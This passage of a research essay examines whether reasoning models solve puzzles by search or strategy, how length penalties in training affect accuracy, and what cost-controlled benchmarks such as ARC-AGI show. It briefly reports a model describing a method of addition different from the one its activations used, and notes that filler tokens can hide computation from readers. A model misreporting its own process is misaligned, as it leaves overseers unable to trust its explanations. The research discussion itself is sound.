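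Models may still give up because an answer looks too long. When the blogger Sean Goedecke gave DeepSeek-R1 the ten-disk puzzle, it wrote early in its chain that generating all 1,023 moves manually was "impossible", and looked for a shortcut. A replication quoted in *give me a reason ing model* found that above about seven disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet stated the algorithm and wrote out an answer without thinking through each step. This could explain why the chains got shorter. A model that already has the method has nothing to search for, although it might make fewer mistakes if it worked through the moves.

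Some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution, because six or more pairs can't cross in a boat for three. The models failed these whatever they wrote. Shojaee and colleagues dropped these cases too, but replied that most models were already failing at three pairs.

Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves Tower of Hanoi with fifteen disks. In a few trials, the models nearly always produced a correct program in under 5,000 tokens, whereas a written list of the solution would have 32,767 moves. The models therefore had the strategy, but they probably hadn't worked it out themselves, since, as Shojaee and colleagues point out, standard programs for these puzzles are likely to be in the training data.

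Less familiar problems make a better test. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 on problems built from circuits of increasing depth. Without tools, both models' accuracy collapsed on deep circuits, even though all their requests ran to completion. Letting them write and run code greatly reduced the collapse. A program can't make up for having no method, so much of the difficulty must have been in carrying out the steps without code. But a correct answer doesn't show whether the program used a clever method or tried every possibility.

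### Search, strategy and copying mistakes

The River Crossing puzzle separated search from strategy fairly well. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro only on solvable versions. The model reliably got 100 pairs across with a four-person boat, but had the most trouble with five pairs and a three-person boat.

The model did better with the larger boat, probably because it allows a simple strategy. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and they repeat this until everyone is over. Every actor stays with their own agent throughout, and 100 pairs need 197 crossings. A boat for three can't carry two pairs, so the pairs have to split up, and few sequences of crossings work. The model thus did best where it could repeat one procedure and worst where it had to search, even though the answer it was searching for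 was much shorter.

The same researchers split Tower of Hanoi into short stages, giving the model the current position each time and asking for the next few moves. The model still failed at about eight disks, so shorter outputs alone didn't solve the problem. The researchers ran only ten trials at each size.

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) looked more closely at how single steps go wrong. They put a good strategy in the prompt, so the models only had to apply it, and asked for one move per call. For Checker Jumping, the strategy describes the losing positions, and any legal move that avoids them is correct.

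In Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini made mistakes at a low and fairly even rate, never above 8% on any step with up to twelve disks. Asking for each move repeatedly can correct such mistakes. Suppose a model picks the right move 92% of the time and otherwise always picks the same wrong one, and a program keeps asking until one move is six votes ahead. The chance of accepting a wrong move at any step is then about one in 2.3 million, which gives a 64% chance of finishing a twenty-disk puzzle without a mistake. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports an error-free solution to the twenty-disk puzzle, found by splitting it into more than a million single steps and voting on each one. Repeated sampling made the steps more reliable but did not supply the strategy for solving the puzzle.

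Voting failed in Checker Jumping because mistakes clustered on a few steps that a model got wrong more than half the time. Most of these mistakes were copying errors. When o4-mini rewrote the board after a move, it tended to drop one red checker from a long row, while GPT-5.2 tended to add a blue one.

The models were more likely to get a hard step right when they started earlier in the solution. With fifteen checkers of each colour, GPT-5.2 got its hardest step right in 50% of attempts when it started at that step, and in all of them when it started two steps earlier. Pushkin and Abbé therefore had models write eight moves at a time from overlapping starting points, then took a vote on the results. With this method, o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with thirteen checkers of each colour, a size at which voting on isolated steps failed.

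So these failures are mostly evidence of whether a model can carry out a strategy hundreds of times without a mistake, and little evidence of whether it can find one.

### Verification, backtracking and subgoals

Outside puzzles, researchers usually sort the steps of a chain of thought into types. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), by Gandhi and colleagues, uses four types. In verification, the model checks its work. In backtracking, it abandons an approach and returns to an earlier point. In subgoal setting, it divides the problem into smaller ones. In backward chaining, it starts from the goal and works out what would lead there.

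These behaviours range from search to strategy. Suppose a model playing Countdown has to make 96 from 5, 7 and 8. There are 108 ways to combine two of the numbers and then combine the result with the third. If the model tries 5 + 7 + 8, then 5 + 7 − 8, and so on through the list, it is enumerating, and it backtracks after every failure. If it starts with products because 96 is large, it is doing guided search. If it divides 96 by 8 and then looks for a way to make 12, it is using a strategy and may need no backtracking.

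Subgoals can save even more attempts on longer problems, because searching two halves separately takes far fewer than searching the whole. But a wrong halfway point may make the problem impossible to solve, so a subgoal is useful only if the model has some knowledge of what a good one looks like.

Gandhi and colleagues found that models which already showed these behaviours improved more through reinforcement learning on Countdown, where backtracking and verification mattered most. A little fine-tuning on examples of the behaviours let models that lacked them improve too. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the behaviour and measured the result. It shows that models benefit from learning how to search. But Countdown is a search game, and Gandhi and colleagues say other behaviours may matter more in programming or writing.

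*Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) has a language model read each chain and count the checks, reversals and subgoals. This is a crude way to measure reasoning, because the count doesn't show whether a check was any good. In one chain that Shojaee and colleagues print, Claude 3.7 Sonnet is solving a river-crossing puzzle. It sends two actors across, leaves both agents behind, and then rejects the move, although it was legal.

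*ReasoningFlow* (2026) records the type of each step and how steps depend on one another. These dependencies could help distinguish a chain that builds on a failed attempt from one that starts again, which a count of reversals can't do. The most useful figures for identifying brute-force search would be how many candidates a chain tries, how many are repeats, and whether a failure changes what comes next.

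### Repeated and abandoned attempts

*Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) argues that reasoning models don't explore systematically. It describes reasoning chains that contain invalid steps, explore the same possibilities repeatedly, and reach conclusions that don't follow from the work. Wandering may succeed on small problems, where a solver can stumble on the answer, but performance drops quickly as the problem grows.

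Wandering can be less efficient than brute force. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had two copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro take turns at Tower of Hanoi, and the pair began to struggle at four disks. In most trials they made legal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal. Four disks have only 81 possible arrangements, so a simple program that kept track of the arrangements it had tried would reach the goal after at most 80 new ones, not counting steps back from dead ends.

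*Circular Reasoning* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which a 32-billion-parameter model attempted an 18-disk Tower of Hanoi with a required number of moves for each disk: one for disk 1, one for disk 2, two for disk 3, and so on up to 2,584 for disk 18. The model began sensibly but ended up repeating the same sentence.

The puzzle is impossible. If disk 1 is the smallest, its only move must take it straight to the target peg, and no other disk can then go underneath it. If disk 1 is the largest, disk 2 has to move out of its way and later join it, which takes two moves instead of one. A short argument like this would have settled the question, much as the colours of the squares settle the domino problem. The model did not find the argument or a new line of search.

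Repetition on easy problems usually comes after the model has finished searching. The survey *From System 1 to System 2* (2025) notes that models like OpenAI's o1 often work through several solutions to simple mathematics problems, and that reasoning models can show uncertainty even over 2 + 3. The extra rounds may serve as checks, but there are few errors to catch in a sum this easy.

### What the text leaves out

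All of this evidence depends on the text reflecting what the model is computing, which it doesn't always do. In 2024, Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman trained small transformers to write a row of dots before answering. With the dots, the transformers solved two artificial problems that they couldn't solve when answering immediately. One involved finding three items in a list that add up to zero.

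The dots hold no written results, but the network does a full pass through its layers for each one, so it can test different combinations at different dots. A list of 12 items has 220 possible groups of three, and a network could in principle enumerate and check them all this way without a reader being able to see it.

However, dots don't let a model do many more steps in sequence, because the last layer's result at one dot can't enter the first layer at the next. They only let it do more work in parallel. An ordinary chain of thought passes results forward through its words. The transformers learned to use the dots only with carefully designed training examples, so the experiment shows that hidden computation is possible, not that it is common in reasoning models.

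Gandhi and colleagues found that example chains of reasoning with wrong answers prepared a model for reinforcement learning about as well as correct ones, provided they contained the right behaviours. Dacheng Li and colleagues reported in 2025 that mistakes in the content of training chains did little harm, while shuffling or deleting steps did a lot. A model can apparently learn when to check its work, go back or break a problem into parts from examples that get the details wrong. But these experiments changed the text used for training, so they don't show that a model ignores the text it is writing.

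There is good evidence that a model often uses the text it writes while thinking. Raju and Netrapalli asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to multiply numbers after rewriting them as polynomials, so that 7,869 became 7x³ + 8x² + 6x + 9, which labels each digit with its place. Flash then did better than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt. They think writing tokens also corrects small errors, because the network has to settle on one exact digit at each step instead of passing on a slightly wrong number.

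Activations, the numbers a network computes as it runs, can show where a model's text differs from its computation. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path estimated the size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model instead described the school method of carrying the one.

Researchers can also find out how much a model needs its chain of thought by taking it away. *Think Fast* (2026) does this with frontier models. In one of its tasks, Tower of London, the model has to rearrange three coloured balls on pegs in the fewest possible moves, from one to seven. Only the first sequence it writes counts, so it can't try out alternatives on the page. If a model solves a seven-move puzzle this way, a chain of thought that lists the same moves may just record a plan it could have made without writing.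 A model can't plan thousands of dependent steps without writing, because it has a limited number of layers. For a puzzle that long, it has to do at least part of the work in the text, even if the text doesn't show how it chose each step.

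## What happens when training charges for time

Developers can train a model to write less by penalizing length, usually to save money. Soatto writes that such a penalty "should not impair reasoning performance" and predicts that it will at some point raise performance on kinds of problems not used in training, even when the saved tokens aren't counted as part of performance.

### Ways to charge for length

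The simplest method is a length penalty. In the version that *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes, a correct answer of L tokens earns

1 − γL,

and a wrong answer earns nothing. If the price of a token, γ, is 0.00005, a correct answer of 2,000 tokens earns 0.90 and a correct answer of 8,000 tokens earns 0.60. A correct answer of more than 20,000 tokens earns less than a wrong one, so γ has to be low enough for the longest chains the model needs.

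A small γ can still produce a strong penalty, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. Suppose a model answers an easy problem correctly four times, twice with 2,000 tokens and twice with 8,000. The short answers get an advantage of +1 and the long ones −1, and these values would be the same if γ were a thousand times smaller. On a harder problem, the group might contain one short correct answer, one long correct answer and two wrong ones. Their advantages are 1.35, 0.58 and −0.96 for each wrong answer, so training still reinforces the long correct answer. The penalty therefore has the strongest effect on problems the model already solves reliably. Even so, *Think Dense, Not Long* reports that simply adding a length penalty to the correctness reward often lowers performance.

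Another method is to put a token budget in the prompt. L1, which Pranjal Aggarwal and Sean Welleck published in 2025, trains a model either to hit the stated number of tokens or to stay below it. A related method, s1, needs no such training. It cuts the model off at the limit, or adds the word "Wait" if the model is about to finish early. With both methods, the user has to guess in advance how many tokens a problem needs.

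Kleinman, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *e1*, avoid the guess by setting the limit relative to the model's usual length. Achille and Soatto are among the co-authors. The prompt ends with a line such as "Let's spend 50% effort", and the model makes 16 attempts. A correct answer earns 1 if its length is below

r × 2.5 × (average length of the correct answers),

where r is the effort, from 0.2 to 1. Every other answer earns 0. For the correct answers of 2,000 and 8,000 tokens, the average is 5,000. At 50% effort the limit is 6,250 tokens, so the short answer earns 1 and the long one earns 0. At 100% the limit is 12,500 and both earn 1.

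The limit depends on both the problem and the model. If correct answers to a harder problem average 10,000 tokens, half effort allows 12,500. As the model learns to write shorter answers, the average falls, and so does the limit.

### What e1 saved, and what transferred

Kleinman and colleagues trained four Qwen models, which had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's chains, on about 40,000 mathematics problems. They then measured how many tokens each model needed to match its earlier accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks. The 1.5-billion-parameter model needed 3.4 times fewer tokens than before on average, the 7-billion model 3.0 times fewer, and the 14- and 32-billion models about half as many. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the largest model stayed 3 percentage points below its earlier accuracy while using 3.7 times fewer tokens.

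At effort levels of 70% or more, accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks rose during training while the reasoning chains got shorter. The model also learned to use more of its tokens on harder problems. In one comparison, it used only about 20% of its tokens on the easiest half of the problems.

These results don't show that the charge improved what the models learned, because reinforcement learning on mathematics usually raises mathematics scores without one. Three tests outside mathematics are more informative. On questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, the 7-billion-parameter model did better than before training and used fewer tokens. But a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning did about as well, so the improved score isn't evidence that the charge helped. On GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and MMLU (a broad test of knowledge), e1 did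 worse than both its starting model and the ordinarily trained model, though it again used far fewer tokens.

These results count against the prediction, with some reservations. The theory is about problems that a solver can search, but all three tests are multiple-choice tests in which the model can't check candidates with a verifier, and MMLU depends heavily on recall.

*Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) also tested transfer by training models on 13,000 mathematics problems with a penalty that adapts to the problem. It reports shorter answers on tasks outside mathematics "with minimal accuracy loss". The habit of stopping once the answer is right evidently carries over to other subjects. That is roughly what Soatto's more modest claim requires, although accuracy fell slightly rather than improving.

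Kleinman and colleagues argue that accuracy alone is the wrong thing to measure, and add the price of time to the error rate:

κ = E + λT,

where E is the share of wrong answers, T the average length and λ the price per token. Suppose λ is 0.00001, and a model makes 40% errors with 2,000 tokens or 35% with 8,000. The totals are 0.42 and 0.43, so the shorter setting is better value although it is less accurate. This is a sensible rule for someone paying the bill. It can't support the prediction about absolute performance, since a model can improve on κ while getting more problems wrong.

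### Shorter chains with better answers

Two sets of experiments on mathematics show accuracy rising as reasoning chains get shorter. *DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) used a crude length penalty, giving no reward to any answer longer than 4,000 tokens. After training, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 wrote 69% fewer tokens and scored at least as well on all five benchmarks. The gains ranged from 0.2 points on AIME 2024 (55.4% to 55.6%) to 4.1 points on Minerva (49.8% to 53.9%).

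The researchers had to change the training algorithm to get this result. With ordinary GRPO, accuracy kept falling as the chains got shorter. At the start, nearly half the training problems gave no signal, mostly because all 16 answers ran over the limit. The researchers discarded these problems, and those the model always solved, until the model had learned to write shorter answers. They also normalised rewards over the whole batch and loosened a limit on how much training can raise the probability of unlikely tokens. Many of the affected tokens were words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", where a chain changes direction. The researchers conclude that earlier losses of accuracy came from poor optimisation, not from the penalty.

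This helps anyone who wants shorter answers, but the main comparison is between a trained model and its starting model. The trained model had both a length penalty and 450 more steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, so either could have raised its scores. Liu, Dong and colleagues also tried several other penalties with the same algorithm. They found that each gave up some accuracy for shorter answers, and that none gave both shorter and more accurate answers than the rest.

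Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, ran the cleaner comparison by training copies of the same model on the same problems for the same number of steps, changing only the method and strength of the length control. Accuracy usually rose with average length, peaked, and then levelled off or fell. On AIME 2024, a copy of Qwen3-4B-Base trained with length control scored 24.7% with answers averaging about 6,600 tokens, while the copy trained with no penalty scored 19.5% with over 12,000. A 1.5-billion-parameter model showed a similar peak on four mathematics and two programming benchmarks. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model, though, training without a penalty matched or slightly beat the best penalised version.

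The 5-point gain on Qwen3-4B-Base is the best evidence here that a length penalty can raise absolute performance, but Nohara and colleagues' explanation for it doesn't favour the theory. They sampled many answers to each problem and checked whether the most common one was correct. By this measure the models kept improving as their chains got longer, even where the accuracy of single answers had levelled off or begun to fall. The most common answer was right on more problems, but a growing share of individual chains ended on a different answer.

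For example, suppose a model gives the right answer 45% of the time and spreads the rest over many wrong ones. A majority vote gets that problem right, while a single attempt usually gets it wrong. A penalty that raises 45% to 60% improves single attempts but doesn't change the vote's result. So the penalised models seem to have become more consistent, although the unpenalised ones could find more of the right answers. The 16,000-token cap on answers during training may also be a simpler cause, since a model that averages over 12,000 tokens probably hits such a cap often.

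Both studies tested only on the subjects used in training, so their results don't show whether penalizing time helps with new kinds of problem.

### Longer chains that do worse

If long chains sometimes cause mistakes, penalizing thinking time during training could raise accuracy without teaching the model anything. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks to look for such mistakes. In one, they name two fruits that you have, such as an apple and an orange, add as many as five irrelevant statements about probabilities, and ask how many fruits you have, so the answer is always 2.

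Claude Opus 4 got nearly all of these questions right with little or no thinking, but only 85 to 90% when it thought for longer. With five distractors, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest reasoning chains to 30% on its longest. The models' reasoning often included the simple answer but then returned to the irrelevant numbers. OpenAI's o3 was steadier, and it did better with more thinking when the distractors were pieces of Python code. Longer thinking didn't lower the models' scores on standard arithmetic tests, so Gema and colleagues had to design new tasks to see the effect.

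They measured length in two ways, and the difference matters for the prediction. First, they asked for more thinking through a token budget or an effort setting. Second, they had the model answer each question five times and compared its shorter chains of thought with its longer ones. On zebra puzzles, where the solver works out who owns what from a list of clues, o3-mini did better at higher effort settings, but among its five answers to the same puzzle, those with longer chains were less often correct.

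Both can be true because a chain may be long because the model went wrong. A model that has misread a clue runs into contradictions and keeps writing. Forcing it to stop sooner would save tokens without correcting the misreading. So a negative correlation between length and accuracy is weak evidence that penalizing length during training would improve accuracy. Opus 4's results on the fruit question are better evidence, since its accuracy fell when the researchers asked for more thinking.

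*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) breaks the correlation down by difficulty for Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. On questions that a model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, accuracy was highest for chains close to the usual length of its correct answers, and lower for both shorter and longer ones. Length made little difference on questions the model nearly always or rarely solved. A length penalty can therefore shorten answers to easy questions with almost no loss of accuracy. On the questions in between, it can raise or lower accuracy more, because chains there can be too short as well as too long.

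### When the charge is too high

A badly set length penalty clearly lowers accuracy on hard problems. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found that penalizing every step by the same amount severely lowered accuracy on AIME. Dividing a total penalty evenly among the steps gave better accuracy, with answers averaging 4,676 tokens, and a selective penalty matched that accuracy with 3,486. Kleinman and colleagues found a similar effect with fixed penalties on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. A base penalty of 0.0001 per token shortened the model's answers and improved its accuracy, but a penalty ten times larger cut answers to under 2,000 tokens on every benchmark and sharply lowered accuracy.

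One of e1's chains shows how a model can fail under a tight limit. The problem asks for the probability that someone can rotate a randomly coloured octagon so that all its blue corners land where there were red ones. At 50% effort, the model writes that it has counted some colourings more than once and needs inclusion–exclusion to correct for this. It writes that this is complicated, returns to a number it had found earlier, and answers 73, adding that it isn't sure. The correct answer is 371. On an easy problem about bags of coins, the model still got the right answer at half effort, using 224 tokens instead of 1,183.

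Developers now often reduce the penalty for length on hard problems. One method that Nohara and colleagues tested multiplies the penalty by the share of attempts that succeed, so the penalty per token is seven times as large for a problem the model solves seven times in eight as for one it solves once in eight. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) relaxes its penalty in a similar way while training on five subjects at once. It still applies the full penalty to any answer that reaches the maximum length, so that the model doesn't just use all the tokens it is allowed.

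This is practical, but it departs from the theory, which predicts that learning helps most on problems that would otherwise take the longest search. Developers have found it best to penalize time least on those problems.

### Shorter attempts or likelier solutions

Proper time is T(h)/ν(h), where T(h) is the length of a solution path and ν(h) is its probability. A length penalty acts directly on T(h), and halving T(h) saves only one bit. Achille and Soatto expect the larger gains from raising ν(h). Increasing a path's probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 saves 6.6 bits.

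Ordinary reinforcement learning already rewards a higher ν(h), so a length penalty mainly adds pressure to reduce T(h). We can roughly separate the two effects in published results by dividing the average length of an attempt by the success rate, which gives the tokens used per correct answer. The table gives this figure for AIME 2024. The first three rows compare a model with its starting model, and the last compares a model with one trained the same way but without the penalty.

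| Model | Tokens per attempt | Accuracy | Bits saved by shorter attempts | Bits saved by higher accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLER, 1.5 billion parameters | 16,916 → 3,551 | 29.8% → 34.4% | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| DLER, 7 billion | 13,241 → 3,230 | 55.4% → 55.6% | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| DLER, Nemotron 8 billion | 9,899 → 3,867 | 66.4% → 63.5% | 1.4 | −0.1 |
| Nohara and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Base | over 12,000 → 6,600 | 19.5% → 24.7% | 0.9 | 0.3 |

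Nearly all the savings come from shorter attempts. But this shortening overstates the change in T(h), the length of a *successful* path. For the 7-billion-parameter DLER model, the number of steps in wrong answers fell by 82%, from 736 to 131, while the number in correct answers fell by 56%, from 245 to 108. Much of what the model learned was to end failing attempts sooner, which saves money but doesn't shorten any solution.

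These benchmarks also leave little room for the gain that the theory predicts. A model that already succeeds 55% of the time can save at most 0.9 bits by becoming more accurate. Larger gains could appear only on problems the model rarely solves, where the evidence is mixed. The 7-billion-parameter DLER model needed 256 attempts per problem to solve 83.3% of AIME 2024 at least once, while its starting model needed 16. At each model's average attempt length, that is about 830,000 tokens per problem against 210,000. The trained model still finished in less than half the time, because its attempts were short and ran in parallel. But it did about four times as much work, so the loss in ν(h) outweighed the saving in T(h) on the hardest problems it could solve. The 1.5-billion-parameter model needed 128 attempts to reach 80%, compared with 64 for its starting model, but used less than half as many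 tokens.

The loss at 7 billion parameters resembles the loss of rare solutions in ordinary RLVR, so the charge may not be to blame.

### A direct test

The experiments so far also lack a condition with unlimited time. Nohara and colleagues' unpenalised comparison runs still had a cap of 16,000 tokens. A chain of that length can try about 320 candidates at 50 tokens each, which replaces only eight bits of knowledge. These models may therefore be too far from the savant regime for a time penalty to help much. Soatto's prediction allows for this because it says only "at some point", but that also makes it hard to refute, since anyone can blame a negative result on too small a budget.

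A fair test would therefore train copies of one base model on the same problems with caps of 4,000, 16,000, 64,000 and 256,000 tokens, and try several time penalties, including zero, at each cap. Every copy would need the same number of training steps. Each combination of cap and penalty would also need several runs with different random seeds, because a difference of a few points on 30 AIME problems can easily be chance.

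The test problems should come from families absent from training, with a reliable verifier and answers too complex to guess. DELTA's generated programming puzzles would work. The base model should solve them rarely but not never, to leave room for a gain of several bits. At test time, all the copies should get the same generous budget, so that none scores higher merely because it finishes in time.

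Researchers would then compare success rates per attempt and coverage over many attempts. If Achille and Soatto are right, the models trained with a time penalty should succeed more often on the new families, and their lead should grow with the training budget. If the penalty only shortens the models' output, their success rates will be the same or lower.

The success rate is a safer measure of the information than directly checking how much probability each model gives to a set of worked solutions. A model trained to be brief will give more probability to brief solutions whether or not it has learned more about the problems.

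## What frontier systems achieve, and at what cost

Outsiders can't train copies of a frontier model under different time limits, but they can compare what successive models achieve for the same money. If a newer model scores higher on the same budget, more search can't explain the gain, because the budget limits how much either model can search. When a score rises only with more spending, the extra money may just have paid for more attempts.

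For example, suppose an old model solves 20% of a test at $1 per problem and 50% at $100, while a new model solves 50% at $1. The new model reaches 50% at a hundredth of the cost, a difference of 6.6 bits (log₂ 100). This comparison can mislead because computing gets cheaper, so a dollar buys more attempts each year, and because the new model may have seen the answers in training. A score can also rise with spending without any guessing, since some strategies take a long chain of reasoning to carry out.

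### Chollet's definition and the bill for o3

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knows, how much experience it gets and how unfamiliar the tasks are. By this definition, a program that plays a game very well after millions of practice rounds may be less intelligent than a person who plays it passably after ten. Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to test this kind of intelligence. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

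In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on 100 of these puzzles with six samples per puzzle, and 87.5% with 1,024. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, has given different estimates of the larger run's cost, including one of about $4,500 per puzzle a year later. Rolf Pfister and Hansueli Jud argued in 2025 that o3 had succeeded by trying huge numbers of combinations of predefined operations, using computing power to make up for a lack of intelligence. The puzzles suit this approach because a solver can check a proposed rule against the example pairs.

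That charge is fair for the last 12 points. The two runs used 33 million and 5.7 billion tokens, but both used about 55,000 tokens per sample, so the larger run consisted of more attempts of the same length. The charge is less convincing for the first 75.7%. GPT-4o, an ordinary model from earlier that year, had scored about 5%, and Chollet himself said that running GPT-4 with more compute could not have matched o3's results. But OpenAI had trained o3 on most of the public practice puzzles, so part of the gain came from experience with the format.

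In 2026, ARC Prize verified a score of 98% on the same test for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at $0.52 per puzzle. It also scored 77% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, at about $0.96 per puzzle. On the original test, it scored higher than o3 at about 1/8,700 of the $4,500 per puzzle estimated for o3. More search can't explain a higher score at a much lower cost, but familiarity with the test may explain some of it. ARC Prize had earlier noticed a Gemini model using the test's usual code of numbers for colours when the prompt hadn't mentioned it, which suggests the puzzles were well represented in its training data.

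### Cheaper results and larger bills

The price drop on ARC-AGI is much steeper than usual. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) collected the prices of running many models on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering, and found that the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten per year. After allowing for cheaper hardware and competition between sellers, it attributed a factor of about three per year to better algorithms. That would amount to 1.6 bits a year if it all came from better guidance, but some of it comes from smaller models that use less compute per token.

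They also point out that much of the progress on difficult tests has depended on more expensive models. Both trends can hold at once because it gets cheaper to match last year's best score, while reaching this year's best score costs more than reaching last year's did at the time.

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in October 2025 that most of the recent gains from reasoning training came from letting models write longer chains of thought, and less from better answers at the same length. Developers pay for training once, but a longer chain raises the cost of every answer. Epoch AI was more optimistic in February 2026, arguing that the extra cost of a new ability doesn't last because later models soon deliver the same result for much less.

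Ord's observation doesn't settle whether the longer chains contain search or strategy, since the model may need the length for either. Epoch AI's observation is more informative, because a solver that relied on blind search would get cheaper only as fast as the hardware did. ARC Prize also notes, in the guide to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, that a single model's score typically levels off as the model gets more time to reason. Where that happens, raising the score much further takes a better model or a better way of running it.

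### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got two very different scores on it on the same day. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* attributes the difference to the harness, the software around the model. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. The table gives the score and the total cost, to the nearest $100, at each reasoning effort setting.

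| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

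Here the higher scores did not cost more. Maximum effort was the cheapest setting in each harness, probably because a model that thinks more before it acts wastes fewer turns. Keeping the hidden reasoning raised scores more than any change in effort did. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter with effort set to "none" than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

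OpenAI had found a similar effect with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard got past the first level. Sol solved all six levels with its reasoning retained and its long conversations condensed. Better memory can help a solver avoid repeating failed attempts and keep a good plan. Astra used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter on games it solved in both harnesses, so the better results there didn't come from a longer search.

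The fairest comparison runs both models on the Standard harness, where Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%. News reports often compare Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which attributes the harness's contribution to the model. A strict comparison would also hold cost equal.

ARC Prize also counted Astra's actions in the games. About 500 members of the public had played them before the launch, and the baseline for each level is the median number of actions by those who completed it. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need far more exploration than people even when they won. It says this is still true of brute-force methods, but that frontier models play about as efficiently as people once they have worked out the rules.

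A model that takes few actions may still search in its reasoning, as a chess player can consider a thousand lines before making one move. But no solver can look ahead in a game whose rules it hasn't discovered, so Astra must have inferred the rules from fairly few observations. This is the best evidence so far that a frontier model does well by Chollet's standard. This evidence is incomplete because OpenAI doesn't publish what Astra trained on, and practice on many similar games would make the achievement less impressive.

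Astra's notes support the view that it worked out the rules. They record objects, positions and plans in a shorthand it made up for each game, such as an ordered list of which mechanisms to extend and which to shorten. In a separate test where it could run code, Astra wrote a program to find paths through a maze, added rules for combat and moving guards, and checked its predictions against what happened. This solution combined insight with brute force, since Astra built a model of the game and had an ordinary program search it. The same was true of the cubic equation, where the model first found a theorem and then tried candidates.

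Astra still costs more than human players. ARC Prize paid people about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. Astra's best run cost about $18,800, which at that rate would have paid for about 1,470 human attempts, far more than the number of games in the test.

### Sixty-eight open problems on a fixed budget

Mathematics allows a cleaner test, because a proof checker can verify an answer that nobody knew in advance. But the mathematician Terence Tao complains in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) that most of the evidence comes from uncontrolled conditions. Companies announce successes but not failures, and they often don't disclose how many attempts were made or how much computation and human help were used.

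He cites First Proof as an exception. In its second round, mathematicians contributed ten research problems that they had solved but never posted online, and experts refereed the answers of four AI systems. The systems produced at least one acceptable solution for seven of the ten problems, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem.

FrontierMath Erdős is Epoch AI's set of 68 open problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom chose from a catalogue of problems that Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Its budgets are stricter, with each model getting one attempt per problem and limits of $300 and 72 hours. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that a pre-release version of Astra solved two problems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

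Luck is unlikely to explain the two out of 68, given the repeated attempts. The table covers every attempt Epoch AI made with Astra on the five problems it eventually solved, including some with larger budgets and different software.

| Problem | Result | Solved in | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 attempts | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
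| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time, always for less than $300, and the other four models failed both. Astra's tokens cost about twice as much as Sol's, so $300 bought Astra about half as many. More search therefore can't explain its lead over Sol on these two problems.

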